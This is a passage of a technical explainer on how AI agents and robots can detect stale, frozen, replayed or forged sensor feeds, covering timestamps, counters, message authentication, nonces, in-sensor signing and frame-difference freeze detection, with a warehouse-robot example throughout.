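# Liveness checks on sensor feeds: how an AI agent can detect stale, frozen or replayed input

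## What makes a sensor feed live, stale or replayed

A liveness check tests whether a sensor feed reflects the world as it is now. An AI agent is a program that runs a trained model in a loop. It takes in sensor readings, uses the model to compute an action, carries the action out, and takes in new readings that show the result. Agents need liveness checks because the model has no access to the world except through those readings. If the readings are ten seconds old, or come from a recording of last Tuesday, they can look normal, but the model will compute an action that suits the world as it was then.

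A feed is the stream of readings or pictures that an agent receives from one sensor, and a frame is a single reading or picture in that stream. For a software agent that operates a computer, the feed is a series of screenshots.

The example used throughout is a warehouse robot that carries pallets along an aisle at 1.5 metres per second and steers by a single camera. The camera takes 30 frames a second, so the robot travels five centimetres between frames. These figures are invented but ordinary. The robot has no second camera to compare with the first, so if the feed is bad, it has very little other information to rely on.

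### The path of one frame

A frame's capture time is the moment when the camera's sensor measures the light from the aisle. The driver, a program that operates the camera, copies the frame into memory and usually attaches a time to it. Another program sends the frame over a network, often just a cable between two computers inside the robot, to the machine that runs the model. The frame waits there in a buffer, which is memory that holds frames until the model is free. The model then takes the frame and computes a steering command, and the motors turn.

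Each of these steps takes time, and the buffer can take a lot. Suppose the model processes 10 frames a second while the camera delivers 30, and the buffer hands frames over in the order they arrived. After six seconds the model has processed 60 frames, all of which the camera took in the first two seconds. The robot is now steering by a picture four seconds old and has travelled six metres since the camera took it. No part has broken and frames are still flowing at full speed, but the feed is too old. Its age is the current time minus the capture time of the newest frame that has reached the model.

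Frames can also repeat, because many programs resend the last good frame when no new one arrives. This avoids flicker on a screen but hides the gap from anything downstream.

Someone can also replace the frame with a different picture, whether in front of the lens with a screen or photograph, in the robot's software before the frame leaves the camera's computer, or on the network. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) covers the network case, in which sensor measurements and control signals both cross a link that an adversary can record from and write to.

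### Stale, frozen, replayed and forged feeds

A feed is stale when its data is too old for the agent's next action. If a robot has moved three metres since its camera took a picture two seconds ago, it can't rely on that picture for braking, but it can still use it to count the pallets on a shelf. A designer therefore has to set an age limit for each action.

A frozen feed still delivers frames, but their content no longer changes with the world. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V744* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers reversing cameras in 1,024,407 Toyota, Lexus and Subaru vehicles. Toyota found that an interruption while the software was drawing the image could freeze the rear view for up to 1.8 seconds, long enough for the warehouse robot to travel 2.7 metres.

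A replayed feed presents genuine frames from an earlier time as current. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) defines the attack on a robot's camera as replacing the current stream with recorded, legitimate observations while the physical robot keeps moving. For example, an attacker might play back yesterday's run down an empty aisle while a forklift stands across it today. The shelves would pass at the right speed and in the right light, and the robot's controller would compute its commands from the recording. A human supervisor watching the same feed would be misled too. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of legged robots under remote control, describes replay as a way to "freeze" the operator's perception while the robot deviates, using the word loosely, since the images in a replay still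 move.

A live forgery is a false feed that someone makes in real time. Unlike a replay, it can react. If the robot turns left, the forged aisle swings to the right, as a real one would, whereas a recording keeps playing unchanged.

### Three questions about a feed

A timer can detect when a feed has stopped arriving. The robot's camera should deliver a frame every 33 milliseconds, so half a second without one means that something has failed. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* concerns a fault of this sort, in which the rear-view image could stay blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver shifted into reverse. A blank screen is obvious to a driver, but a missing feed may not be obvious to an agent. If a program repeats the last good frame, the model receives a frozen feed instead of a missing one.

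A frame is new if the sensor captured it after the previous frame and recently enough for the task. The robot with the overfull buffer fails this test even though frames arrive constantly.

A sensor feed is live if it depends on the current state of the world. If a pallet fell into an aisle now, a live feed of the aisle would change. A sensor can fail this test even if it takes a new measurement every second. For example, a thermometer with a stuck element reports 21.0 degrees each time, with a correct and recent capture time on every reading.

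| State of the feed | Is anything arriving? | Is it new? | Does it depend on the world now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off | No | No | No |
| Late | Yes | No | No, only on the world earlier |
| Frozen: last picture repeats | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen: sensor is stuck | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replayed | Yes | No, though it may carry new timestamps | No |
| Live forgery | Yes | Yes | Only as far as the forger lets it |

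The table lists the true answers, which an agent cannot always find out. It also shows that a feed which depends on the world now must be arriving and must be new, so a perfect test of dependence would make the other tests unnecessary. In practice, designers keep all of them because a program can check arrival and newness on every frame with just a clock and a subtraction. Testing dependence requires a second sensor, a model of how the picture should change, or a deliberate change in the scene or the robot's movement that a live feed has to show. The result also applies only to the period of the test, since someone could switch to a recording a moment later.

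Dependence is also hard to judge when the scene barely changes, as when the robot waits in an empty aisle at night. A check that looks only for change would fail the camera feed even though it is live. This is a false alarm, and a robot that stops for every one will move few pallets.

### Other meanings of "liveness"

"Liveness" has at least two other established uses, neither of which concerns the age of a sensor reading. Banks and identity services run face liveness tests to check that a real person is in front of the camera, rather than a photograph, a mask or a synthetic face. Some of these tests require the person to blink or turn, and prompting for a response can also help check a sensor feed. But a sensor check tests whether the feed is live, regardless of whether it shows a person, so it should accept a live feed of an empty aisle and reject a recording of someone real.

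Software operators use the word "liveness" for health probes. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, part of the manual for a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, describes a liveness probe as a periodic test that decides when to restart a program, such as when a deadlock leaves it running but making no progress. By default, Kubernetes runs the probe every ten seconds and restarts the program after three failures in a row. The simplest probe only tries to open a network connection to the program, and counts the program as healthy if the connection opens, even if the program closes it at once. The robot's camera program could keep passing such a probe while sending the same picture 30 times a second.

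In network security, liveness has a meaning much closer to the one needed here. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it as assurance to the recipient that the originator is freshly transmitting the data and that nobody, including the originator, is replaying it from a previous transmission. This is nearly enough for a sensor, but it doesn't rule out a delay between capture and transmission. If a robot's camera takes a picture, holds it in memory for a minute and then sends it for the first time, the transmission is fresh and nothing has been replayed, but the picture is a minute old. An agent that acts on the world therefore has to go by capture time.

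### Why an authentic frame can still be old

A digital signature is a number that the camera computes from a frame with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the frame's authenticity, meaning that it came from a device with the secret key and that nobody has altered it since. Authenticity is separate from freshness, which means that the frame was captured recently enough for the task.

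If a robot's camera signs a frame on Monday and someone plays it back on Tuesday, the signature still verifies, because the camera did make the frame and the data hasn't changed. Encryption does not prevent this either, since a person can record encrypted data and send it again without being able to read it. To detect the old frame, the receiver needs a value inside the signed data that ties the frame to a time, such as a capture time or a running count, and must compare it with its own clock or record.

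Engineers already separate freshness from authenticity when they build software in which AI agents identify themselves to one another. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* describes a design in which the verifier sends a random value, the freshness nonce, alongside the value it already used to tie a response to its challenge. The other party must return the nonce inside its signed response, and the verifier's code rejects a wrong nonce before checking the signature. When the caller requires freshness, the code also skips its cache of earlier results, since an old "verified" is as out of date as an old message. The design deals with identity rather than cameras, but the same reasoning applies to sensor feeds. A correct signature over the wrong nonce is good evidence of who sent the message but no evidence that the sender has just produced it.

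Frames from a cheap camera can also be fresh without being signed. That may be all the designer needs in a closed robot where the only realistic danger is a fault.

### Four causes, from faults to live forgery

How strong a check has to be depends on what made the feed go wrong. A fault is the easiest cause to deal with because it does not adapt to the check, but it can be hard to foresee. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V315* (2025) covers 1,076,138 Ford and Lincoln vehicles in which the rear-view image could be frozen, missing or delayed. The cause was in the wireless part of the infotainment software, where steps running in the wrong order could reset the whole system. According to the filing, a frozen image can create a "false representation of where the vehicle is relative to its surroundings", and the driver gets no warning. Ford knew of one alleged minor crash and no injuries.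 In Toyota's case, the image could freeze only if the driver shifted into reverse between 0.7 and 2.6 seconds after switching on and two further conditions of timing and movement were met. Ordinary test drives could easily miss a fault like that, which is a reason to check the feed while the machine is running as well as before it ships.

The next case is a person who replays a recording without knowing that a check exists. This takes little skill. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), a study of attack detection for factory robots, notes that the attacker does not need to fully understand the robot's dynamics. The attacker does need to choose the right moment. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* divides the attack into recording and playback, and assumes that the system has settled into a steady state before playback begins. Otherwise the recorded signal differs from what the system's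 own model predicts, and the attack is easy to detect. For example, a recording of the warehouse robot driving straight will pass while the robot drives straight, but will look wrong as soon as it turns a corner.

An attacker who knows of the check can prepare for it, for example by choosing a recording that matches the robot's planned route. Keeping the method secret is a poor defence against this. A better one is to use a value that did not exist when the attacker made the recording, such as a random light pattern in the aisle or a small random addition to the steering commands. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* uses a random addition of this kind. It assumes that the attacker can observe and replace everything the camera sends but cannot measure the secret signal in the commands, so the replayed pictures lack the signal's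 effect. The argument would fail if the attacker could measure the signal.

The hardest case is a person who forges the feed live, because the forger can respond to a random change after it happens. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, fabricated a physical robot arm's joint readings in real time, and the robot's security layer passed them on as authentic. They forged only a single image, of the finished task, and judged it impractical for an attacker to forge coherent live video from several cameras. That judgement doesn't cover the warehouse robot, which has one camera. It also depends on what image generation can do in 2026, so a designer should not count on it for the life of a robot. A random change in the aisle still offers some protection against a live forger if the correct response must appear sooner than the forger can detect the change and draw it.

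## Timestamps, counters and signatures on each frame

The liveness checks that need the least computation use only a few values sent with each frame, such as its capture time and a counter that goes up by one per frame, and not the image itself. A program can test these values with one or two subtractions, so it can check every frame. The checks are only as reliable as the values, which depend on which device wrote them and when.

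### A receiver, step by step

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera numbers its frames and stamps each one with a capture time. The designer decides that at 1.5 metres per second the robot may steer by a picture up to 100 milliseconds old, which corresponds to 15 centimetres of travel. The camera's clock and the robot's main clock agree to within 5 milliseconds. The receiver, which is the program that takes in frames for the model, could then work like this:

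```
MAX_AGE     = 100 ms
TIMEOUT     = 100 ms
CLOCK_ERROR = 5 ms

last_counter  = 0
last_accepted = time at start

when a frame arrives:
    now  = receiver's clock
    age  = now - frame.capture_time
    step = frame.counter - last_counter

    if step <= 0:
        reject: repeated or out of order
    else if age < -CLOCK_ERROR:
        reject: capture time is in the future
    else:
        last_counter = frame.counter
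        if step > 1:
            report (step - 1) lost frames
        if age + CLOCK_ERROR > MAX_AGE:
            reject: stale
        else:
            accept
            last_accepted = now

every 10 ms, whether or not a frame arrives:
    if now - last_accepted >= TIMEOUT:
        report a timeout

just before the model uses a frame:
    if now - frame.capture_time + CLOCK_ERROR > MAX_AGE:
        discard it
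```

In the run below, frames normally take 20 milliseconds to reach the receiver. The link loses frame 3. It then stalls and delays frame 5, so a program along the way resends frame 4 to fill the gap. All times are in milliseconds.

| Receiver's clock | Counter | Capture time | Age | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1 | Accept |
| 53 | 2 | 33 | 20 | 1 | Accept |
| 120 | 4 | 100 | 20 | 2 | Accept, report one lost frame |
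| 153 | 4 | 100 | 53 | 0 | Reject: repeated |
| 220 | none | none | none | none | Timeout |
| 243 | 5 | 133 | 110 | 1 | Reject: stale |
| 245 | 6 | 167 | 78 | 1 | Accept |

The repeated frame was only 53 milliseconds old, so it would have passed the age test, and only the counter shows that it is a repeat. This repeat also shows why the timer should restart on accepted frames rather than on every arrival. If the repeat at 153 had restarted the timer, the timeout would have moved to 253, and frame 5 would have arrived before then. The receiver would never have reported that the robot went more than 100 milliseconds without a usable picture.

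The last test in the code deals with the overfull buffer described earlier, by computing the age again at the moment of use.

### Why arrival time cannot replace capture time

Some cameras supply no capture time. Stamping their frames on arrival hides any delay in transit, because every frame then starts with a recorded age of zero.

The spacing of arrivals doesn't help much either. A frame's arrival time is its capture time plus its delay, so for two frames in a row:

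*gap between arrivals = gap between captures + change in delay*

A constant delay cancels out of this equation. If a video link holds every frame for four seconds, the frames still arrive 33 milliseconds apart, their counters are correct, and no timeout occurs. Arrival times show whether a delay is growing or shrinking, but not how long it is.

A capture time can also be wrong by a smaller amount if a program writes it too late. When the driver stamps a frame after copying it into memory, the stamp doesn't account for the time the sensor took to collect the light and send the picture. Stamping the frame inside the sensor makes this error much smaller.

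### How clock error enters the age

The receiver subtracts a time on the camera's clock from a time on its own, so any disagreement between the clocks goes straight into the result:

*measured age = true age + receiver's clock error − camera's clock error*

If the camera's clock is 80 milliseconds fast, a frame that is 150 milliseconds old has a measured age of 70 milliseconds and passes. If the clock is 80 milliseconds slow, a good frame that is 30 milliseconds old has a measured age of 110 milliseconds and causes a false alarm.

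The code therefore adds the largest possible clock error to the measured age before comparing it with the limit. If the error bound is right, every frame that passes is within the limit. This leaves less room for real delay, 95 milliseconds in this example. If the clocks could disagree by 100 milliseconds, no frame with a positive measured age would pass.

Clocks also drift. A clock that runs 50 parts per million fast gains 4.3 seconds a day and would use up the robot's entire 100-millisecond limit in 33 minutes. The camera's clock therefore needs regular corrections, and the error bound has to hold until the next one. The test for capture times in the future gives some warning that the corrections have stopped. With a normal delay of 20 milliseconds and a margin of 5, it fires once the camera's clock is more than 25 milliseconds fast. A slow clock never triggers this test, but it makes frames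 look older, which causes false alarms.

### Deadline, Lifespan and Liveliness in ROS 2

Few robot builders write all of this themselves. Many use ROS 2, open-source software that carries messages between a robot's programs. One program publishes messages on a named topic, such as one for the front camera's pictures, and others subscribe to it. In *ROS QoS*, Burek (2019) argued that ROS should add three timing settings from the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard for passing messages. ROS 2's *Quality of Service settings* documents how they now work.

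In ROS, the Deadline setting is the longest expected gap between messages on a topic. The subscriber can register a function for ROS to run when a gap is longer. Burek notes that the timing stops at the layer below the user's program, so a message can meet its deadline and then wait in the program.

Lifespan, the closest of the three to an age limit, sets how long a message stays valid after its source timestamp. ROS drops messages that have expired. By default, the source timestamp is when the camera program wrote the message, although DDS lets a program supply another time. A picture that had already spent four seconds in the driver's memory is therefore treated as new. Lifespan also relies on the two machines having synchronised clocks. If DDS detects that they don't, it may count from when the message is received instead, which leaves the transit time out of its age. According to the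 ROS 2 documentation, expired messages are dropped silently, so the robot's designer needs a separate timer to detect when no usable messages are arriving.

Liveliness tests whether the publisher is still running. In the automatic mode, a message from any of a program's publishers marks all of them as alive for a set period. If the robot's camera program also publishes its temperature once a second, the temperature messages can keep the picture topic "alive" after the pictures stop. The DDS definition that Burek reproduces recommends this mode only for detecting failures of a whole process. Like the Kubernetes probe, it can miss a broken camera program that is still running. The stricter manual mode requires the program to publish on the topic in question or explicitly declare it alive.

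These checks are off by default. ROS 2 leaves all the durations unspecified, and the underlying middleware usually treats that as infinite. Turning a check on at only one end can cut off the feed. If the model's program requests a 100-millisecond deadline and the camera program offers none, ROS 2 won't connect them, though it reports the mismatch as an event.

The default ROS 2 queue keeps the last ten messages. At 30 frames a second, that is a third of a second, in which the robot travels half a metre. ROS 2 also provides a sensor data profile with a shorter queue, which can lose some messages but delivers more recent ones.

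### Counters and checksums in cars

Carmakers have a similar problem because a car's many small computers exchange messages over shared wires. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and their suppliers, publishes common software standards, including the *E2E Protocol Specification*. The specification describes "end-to-end" protection, in which the sender adds check values to each message, including a counter, a data identifier and a checksum, and the final receiver tests them, whatever equipment lies in between. It also provides for a timeout.

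The checksum is a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a special form of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the remainders. An 8-bit remainder has 256 possible values, so random data passes the check about once in 256 tries.

*autosar-e2e*, the Docs.rs manual for an independent implementation, lists the faults each value detects. The CRC detects corrupted data, the counter detects lost, duplicated or out-of-order messages, and the identifier detects messages delivered to the wrong place. A message that never arrives has no values to check, so only the timeout protects against the whole stream stopping.

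These counters can be very short, because space in a car's messages is scarce. Lib.rs' *e2e-protection*, another independent toolkit, includes an AUTOSAR-like profile with a 4-bit counter that runs from 0 to 14 and then restarts. At the robot camera's 30 frames a second, it would repeat every half second. If the link then lost exactly 15 frames, the next frame would carry the expected number and the receiver would report no loss. A timeout shorter than half a second would catch this, so a designer has to choose the counter length and timeout together.

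The same combination is available on the cable between a camera and its processor. MIPI Alliance is an industry body that standardises connections inside phones, cars and other devices. Its *MIPI CSE* describes extensions to CSI-2, a widely used camera connection. They include a CRC for transmission errors, a frame counter for lost or duplicated frames, and timeout monitoring.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

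On 22 May 2021, a fault in the camera feed nearly brought down Ingenuity, NASA's small helicopter on Mars. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains what happened.

Ingenuity tracked its motion with an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Adding up those measurements gives position and speed, but small errors accumulate, so the helicopter corrected them with a camera that photographed the ground 30 times a second. For each picture, the navigation software read the timestamp, predicted where known rocks and ripples should appear at that time, and compared the prediction with the picture. It treated the difference as an error in its own estimate of position, speed and tilt.

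About 54 seconds into the flight, the helicopter lost a single picture. That loss alone would have mattered little, but every later picture arrived with the wrong timestamp, so the software kept comparing each picture with a prediction for a different moment. It corrected for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter began to swing back and forth, tilting more than 20 degrees, with spikes in power consumption.

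Grip doesn't give the size of the timing error or the exact software fault. Sending pictures and timestamps through separate queues could cause such an error. If a picture drops out but its timestamp stays, each later picture gets the timestamp of the picture before it. If that happened here, the error would be 33 milliseconds, during which the ground moves about 13 centimetres at the planned speed of 4 metres per second.

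Most of the checks in the receiver above would have missed this. The timestamps would still advance by 33 milliseconds per picture, the feed would never stop for long, and an error of one frame would fit inside almost any age limit. A counter written into the picture at the camera would have caught it, because the count would jump by two while the timestamp advanced by only one frame's worth. The mismatch also lasts. For a camera with a steady frame rate, this quantity should stay almost constant:

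*capture time − counter × time between frames*

After the fault, it would be 33 milliseconds too low for the rest of the flight, so the software could have detected the problem at any later picture and stopped using the camera for corrections. Better still, the camera can write the time and the picture into one record, so that they can only be lost together.

Ingenuity had no such check, but it survived because its designers had left room for error. The flight controller could tolerate large errors, including timing errors, without becoming unstable. The software also ignored the camera during the last part of every descent to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground. Once it stopped using the images, the helicopter stopped swinging, levelled out and touched down at its designed speed, within about 5 metres of the target.

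### Protecting the stamps from an attacker

The checks so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the receiver. An attacker who can read and write to the link can take the last counter, add one and compute a matching CRC, since a CRC doesn't depend on a secret. Even the link inside an ordinary camera is vulnerable. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that the standard connection between image sensor and processor has no authentication, and that commercially available adapters can feed the processor video from a computer, which it accepts as coming from its own camera.

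A message authentication code (MAC) replaces the CRC with a short tag that an attacker cannot compute without a secret key. The camera calculates the tag from the frame and the key. The receiver, which has the same key, recalculates the tag and rejects the frame if the two differ. A MAC is usually much faster than a digital signature. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, but this hardly matters when the camera and the receiver belong to the same robot. If outsiders must be able to verify the frames, the camera needs a signature.

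Like a signature, the tag has to cover the counter and capture time as well as the picture, or an attacker could attach new values to an old picture.

#### Authenticated counters

If each frame's message authentication code (MAC) covers the counter, the receiver rejects a recording from yesterday because it has already passed those numbers. Jang describes this method for the camera link, using either a rising sequence number or a fresh random value in each frame's tag.

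If the receiver restarts with its counter at zero and the same key, it will accept every old recording again. To prevent this, it can store the last number permanently or agree on a new key with the camera at each start. The counter must also never wrap round under one key, so four bits are too few. At 30 frames a second, a 32-bit counter lasts about four and a half years before wrapping.

An authenticated counter proves the order of frames but not their age. An attacker on the network could delay the entire feed by ten seconds while keeping the frames in order. Every tag would be valid and every number would be the next one expected, but the robot would be 15 metres past the point where each frame was captured.

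#### Authenticated times and the replay window

To limit the delay, the receiver can check an authenticated capture time. It accepts a frame with capture time *t* if

*0 ≤ now − t ≤ W*

where *W* is the length of the window in seconds. Now suppose an attacker records a valid frame and plays it back *d* seconds after its capture. The receiver computes *now − t = d*, so the frame passes whenever *d* is no greater than *W*. The MAC makes no difference, because the frame is genuine. A time window therefore admits every replay younger than *W*, and a two-second window lets the robot steer by a picture from three metres back.

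The designer can shrink the window only so far. It has to allow for the longest normal delay, *D*, and the largest clock error, *e*, or good frames will fail:

*W ≥ D + e*

The same clock error can make a frame look younger than it is, so the true age of an accepted frame can reach *W + e*, the window plus the clock error. Inside the warehouse robot, the delay is at most 60 milliseconds and the clock error is 5 milliseconds, so the smallest workable window is 65 milliseconds. A replayed frame could then be up to 70 milliseconds old, which corresponds to about 10 centimetres of travel. Over a mobile network with delays of up to two seconds, it could be old enough to correspond to more than three metres of travel.

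Using a counter together with the window stops the attacker from showing the same frame twice within that window. The attacker can then only delay each frame once, by up to *W*.

#### Nonces

To use a nonce, the receiver picks a random value that it has never used before, notes the time on its own clock and sends the value to the camera. The camera includes the value in the data for the next frame's tag. When the frame arrives, the receiver checks the tag and measures how long the exchange took. Since nobody could have known the nonce before the receiver sent it, the camera must have made the tag after that moment. The receiver measures the time using only its own clock, so the two devices' clocks don't have to agree.

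A nonce limits the age of the tag, but it limits the age of the picture only if the camera captures the frame after receiving the nonce. Otherwise, the camera could attach a new tag to a picture that was already in memory.

Using a new nonce for every frame requires the receiver to send the camera a message each time. The receiver could instead send a nonce once a second and use a counter for the frames in between. An attacker could then hold frames back for up to about a second before the receiver detected the old nonce.

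#### Epochs, and the methods compared

Freshness is also a standard problem in remote attestation, in which a device proves to a distant verifier what hardware and software it is running. The verifier needs to know that the evidence describes the device's current state, since someone may have tampered with the device recently. Microsoft's summary of RFC 9334, the internet standards document on remote attestation, in the agent-identity design mentioned earlier lists nonces, timestamps and epochs as ways to establish this. The RFC itself, *RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023), calls the epoch method "implicit timekeeping".

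In the epoch method, a trusted source broadcasts a new value at intervals, and every device includes the latest value in the data it signs. Fossati, Pan and Bormann (2025) call the source an "Epoch Bell" in the draft standard *Epoch Markers* and compare its markers to clock ticks. Devices that receive the markers don't need their own clock to establish freshness. The standard was still a draft in July 2026, when IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026) explained how a marker can also serve as the nonce in a challenge and response.

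In a warehouse with fifty robots and wall cameras, broadcasting one marker a second could replace fifty separate exchanges. Receivers would probably have to accept the previous marker as well as the current one, because messages take time to spread. A replayed frame up to about two seconds old could then pass the check.

| What the MAC or signature covers | What the receiver needs | Which old frames still pass |
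|---|---|---|
| Picture only | The key | Any genuine frame, of any age |
| Picture and counter | The key and the last number | Frames that an attacker delays and delivers once, in order |
| Picture and capture time | The key and a synchronised clock | Any frame younger than the window |
| Picture and nonce | The key and a way to send to the camera | Frames captured since the receiver sent the nonce |
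| Picture and epoch marker | The key and the broadcast | Frames from any epoch the receiver still accepts |

### Signing inside the camera

A tag protects a frame only from the point where the tag is added. If a program on the robot's main computer signs the frames, an attacker can change them on the cable before they reach the computer. Several designs therefore now sign frames in the image sensor or close to it.

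The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* is the most relevant standard for cars and robots. It protects data from the sensor chip to the chip that processes the pictures. The two chips first authenticate each other, then the sensor adds message authentication codes (MACs) to the data it sends. The designer chooses how often to send a MAC, such as once per message or once per frame. Sensors with little computing power can use a method that only protects the data against changes, while more powerful ones can also encrypt it.

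A system that supports the framework may still leave some pixels unprotected, because the designer can apply protection to only part of a frame or switch it off, and can change the setting from one frame to the next. MIPI Alliance's framework also applies the security functions to the image data before the safety functions, so a designer who relies on a frame counter against replay should confirm that the MAC covers that particular counter.

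The core of the framework dates from April 2024, when version 2.0 of the camera extensions added security to the earlier safety functions. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* reports that a specification for the commands sent to the camera followed in December 2025. MIPI Alliance scheduled updates for mid-2026 that would halve the handshake operations needed before secure video can start, and companion specifications for later that year. Only members can get the documents, which makes independent review harder. Commercial products exist, including one for chip designers presented in Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data*.

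Broadcasters have a different standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It defines signed records, called manifests, of where a picture or video came from and who has edited it. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) sets out two methods for live video. The first puts a manifest in every segment of the stream. The second puts a full manifest and a set of temporary keys in the opening segment, and a much smaller signature in each later one (Streaming Video Technology Alliance, *VSI/EMSG Validation*). Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports that temporary keys reduced the extra data to 0.56 percent of the stream, compared with about 5 percent in earlier work that put a manifest in every segment of low-quality video.

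The checks on these segments resemble the robot's. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *validateC2paManifestBoxSegment*, the manual for one validation function, lists checks on the content, the sequence number, the stream identifier and the link to the previous segment's manifest. A segment copied from another broadcast should therefore fail. But segments typically last one to ten seconds, according to Irdeto, a video security company. A receiver needs the whole segment before it can check the signature, and by then the warehouse robot has travelled 1.5 to 15 metres. The method therefore suits a viewer or a security archive much better than a machine that steers by the feed.

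Apple has moved signing closest to the point of capture. In September, Apple (2026) introduced a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro in which the sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture and its firmware cannot modify them. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) describes how the sensor generates its own key pair during manufacturing and, according to Apple, never releases the private key.

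Apple's design dates a picture using signed time tokens from Apple's servers rather than the phone's clock. The phone collects a token about every 15 minutes on average, and the most recent one gives the earliest possible capture time. After taking the picture, the phone requests a second token, which gives the latest possible time. If the phone is offline, it gets the second token when it reconnects, as Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* explains, so the interval can become much longer.

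An interval of 15 minutes is good enough for a news photograph but too long for braking. A robot could use the same construction with a token every 50 milliseconds. It wouldn't need the second token, because a frame must be captured before it arrives.

### Old pictures with valid stamps

A stamp records only when a device wrote it, so if the device puts a new time and counter on an old picture and signs the result, every check in this section passes. Even without an attacker, a camera program that fails to fetch a new picture may restamp the last one still in memory, 30 times a second. Jang calls the general problem with signing in software "garbage in, gospel out", because the signature confirms only what data the program received. Detecting the repetition requires checking the picture itself.

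Remote attestation only partly closes this gap, because it identifies a program but doesn't verify what the program does. Husain and Nguyen showed this with two versions of a photo-processing program in a simulation of Apple's cloud service. Both versions passed the same attestation checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs, but one secretly kept data from which the researchers could reconstruct its 64-by-64-pixel input. Their concern was privacy, but the equivalent problem for a robot would be a camera that proves it is running the approved software, even though that software timestamps frames too late.

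A stolen key is a more complete failure, because whoever has it can sign any picture with any time, counter or nonce. Jang recounts how the security firm ElcomSoft extracted private signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras. Keeping the key in protected hardware makes it harder to steal, and revoking it limits the damage once someone notices the theft. A check that depends on how the scene responds to something, such as a random light pattern, can still work after the key is stolen.

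Finally, an attacker can leave the camera alone and put a screen in front of it. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after Apple published its design. The sensor still measures the light at the stated time, and its signature is correct. If someone played yesterday's recording on a large display in the warehouse aisle, the robot would receive images of the display with current timestamps, correct counters and valid signatures.

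## Detecting a frozen picture or a stuck reading

If a camera program puts a new timestamp on an old frame, the receiver can detect the repetition only by comparing the frame's content with that of earlier frames. Random noise in the camera makes this easier, because it makes frames differ slightly even when the scene is motionless.

### Why two frames of a still scene differ

Light reaches a camera's sensor as separate photons, and the number that hit a given pixel during one exposure varies by chance. The electronics that read the pixel add small errors. A typical camera reports brightness as a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white. If the warehouse robot stands still in front of a shelf, the same pixel might read 118, 121, 119 and 120 in four successive frames.

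Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, so that about two thirds of readings fall within 2 levels of the true brightness. The chance that a pixel gives the same whole number in two frames is then about

*1 / (2 × σ × √π) = 1 / (2 × 2 × √π) ≈ 0.14*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. One pixel therefore repeats its value about one time in seven. If 1,000 pixels have independent noise, the chance that they all repeat at once is 0.14 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

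Even with 15 independent pixels at 30 frames a second, all 15 would repeat by chance about once in 6,000 years. So if two raw frames (frames exactly as the sensor measured them) are identical, the receiver can safely treat the second as a copy.

### Where the noise disappears

Most programs receive processed frames. Video compression divides the picture into blocks and, if a block has barely changed, saves data by storing only an instruction to copy it from the previous frame. Noise of 2 grey levels is often small enough for the compressor to discard, so a live feed of a still aisle can contain many identical frames in a row.

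Many cameras also reduce noise by averaging recent frames. If a camera averages the last 16, each new average replaces only one frame, so it changes very little. After rounding, about 86 percent of pixels repeat their previous value. The chance that 1,000 independent pixels all repeat is no more than about 10⁻⁶⁶, so a test for exact repeats would still work, though a test that measures the size of the change could fail.

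Very dark and very bright pixels have no visible noise, because the camera cannot report values below 0 or above 255. In an unlit aisle, most pixels may read 0 in every frame. The receiver should therefore use only mid-range pixels, for example those from 20 to 235. If too few remain, it should report the check as inconclusive, since a dark picture is not evidence of a freeze.

### Comparing hashes

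A hash is a short number that a program computes from a larger piece of data, such as a frame. If even one bit of the frame changes, the hash almost certainly changes. The receiver computes the hash of each picture and compares it with the previous picture's hash. It must leave out the timestamp and counter, because a change in either would give a repeated picture a new hash.

The hash must also be long enough that different frames rarely match. With a 32-bit checksum, two different frames match by chance about once in 4.3 billion comparisons, or once every four and a half years at 30 frames a second. Waiting for a second match in a row makes the risk of a false match negligible.

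The receiver can also keep older hashes. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, whose hashes take up less than a megabyte at eight bytes each. The receiver can look up each new hash in this store to catch a faulty program that alternates between two old pictures, which it would miss if it compared each frame only with the previous one. The lookup also catches an exact replay of anything the robot saw in the past hour.

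Changing one pixel by one grey level is enough to defeat the comparison. Recompressing a frozen picture can cause such a change by accident.

### Measuring how much the picture changes

A more tolerant test measures the average difference between frames and allows for small changes. FFmpeg, a widely used free program for processing video, includes a filter called freezedetect that does this. According to FFmpeg's *vf_freezedetect.c*, the filter's source code, it works as follows:

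1. The filter keeps one earlier frame as a reference. It subtracts the reference from each new frame, pixel by pixel, and averages the sizes of the differences.
2. It divides the average by the full brightness range. If the result is at most 0.001, the picture counts as still. Otherwise the new frame becomes the reference.
3. If the picture stays still for two seconds, the filter reports a freeze that began at the reference frame.

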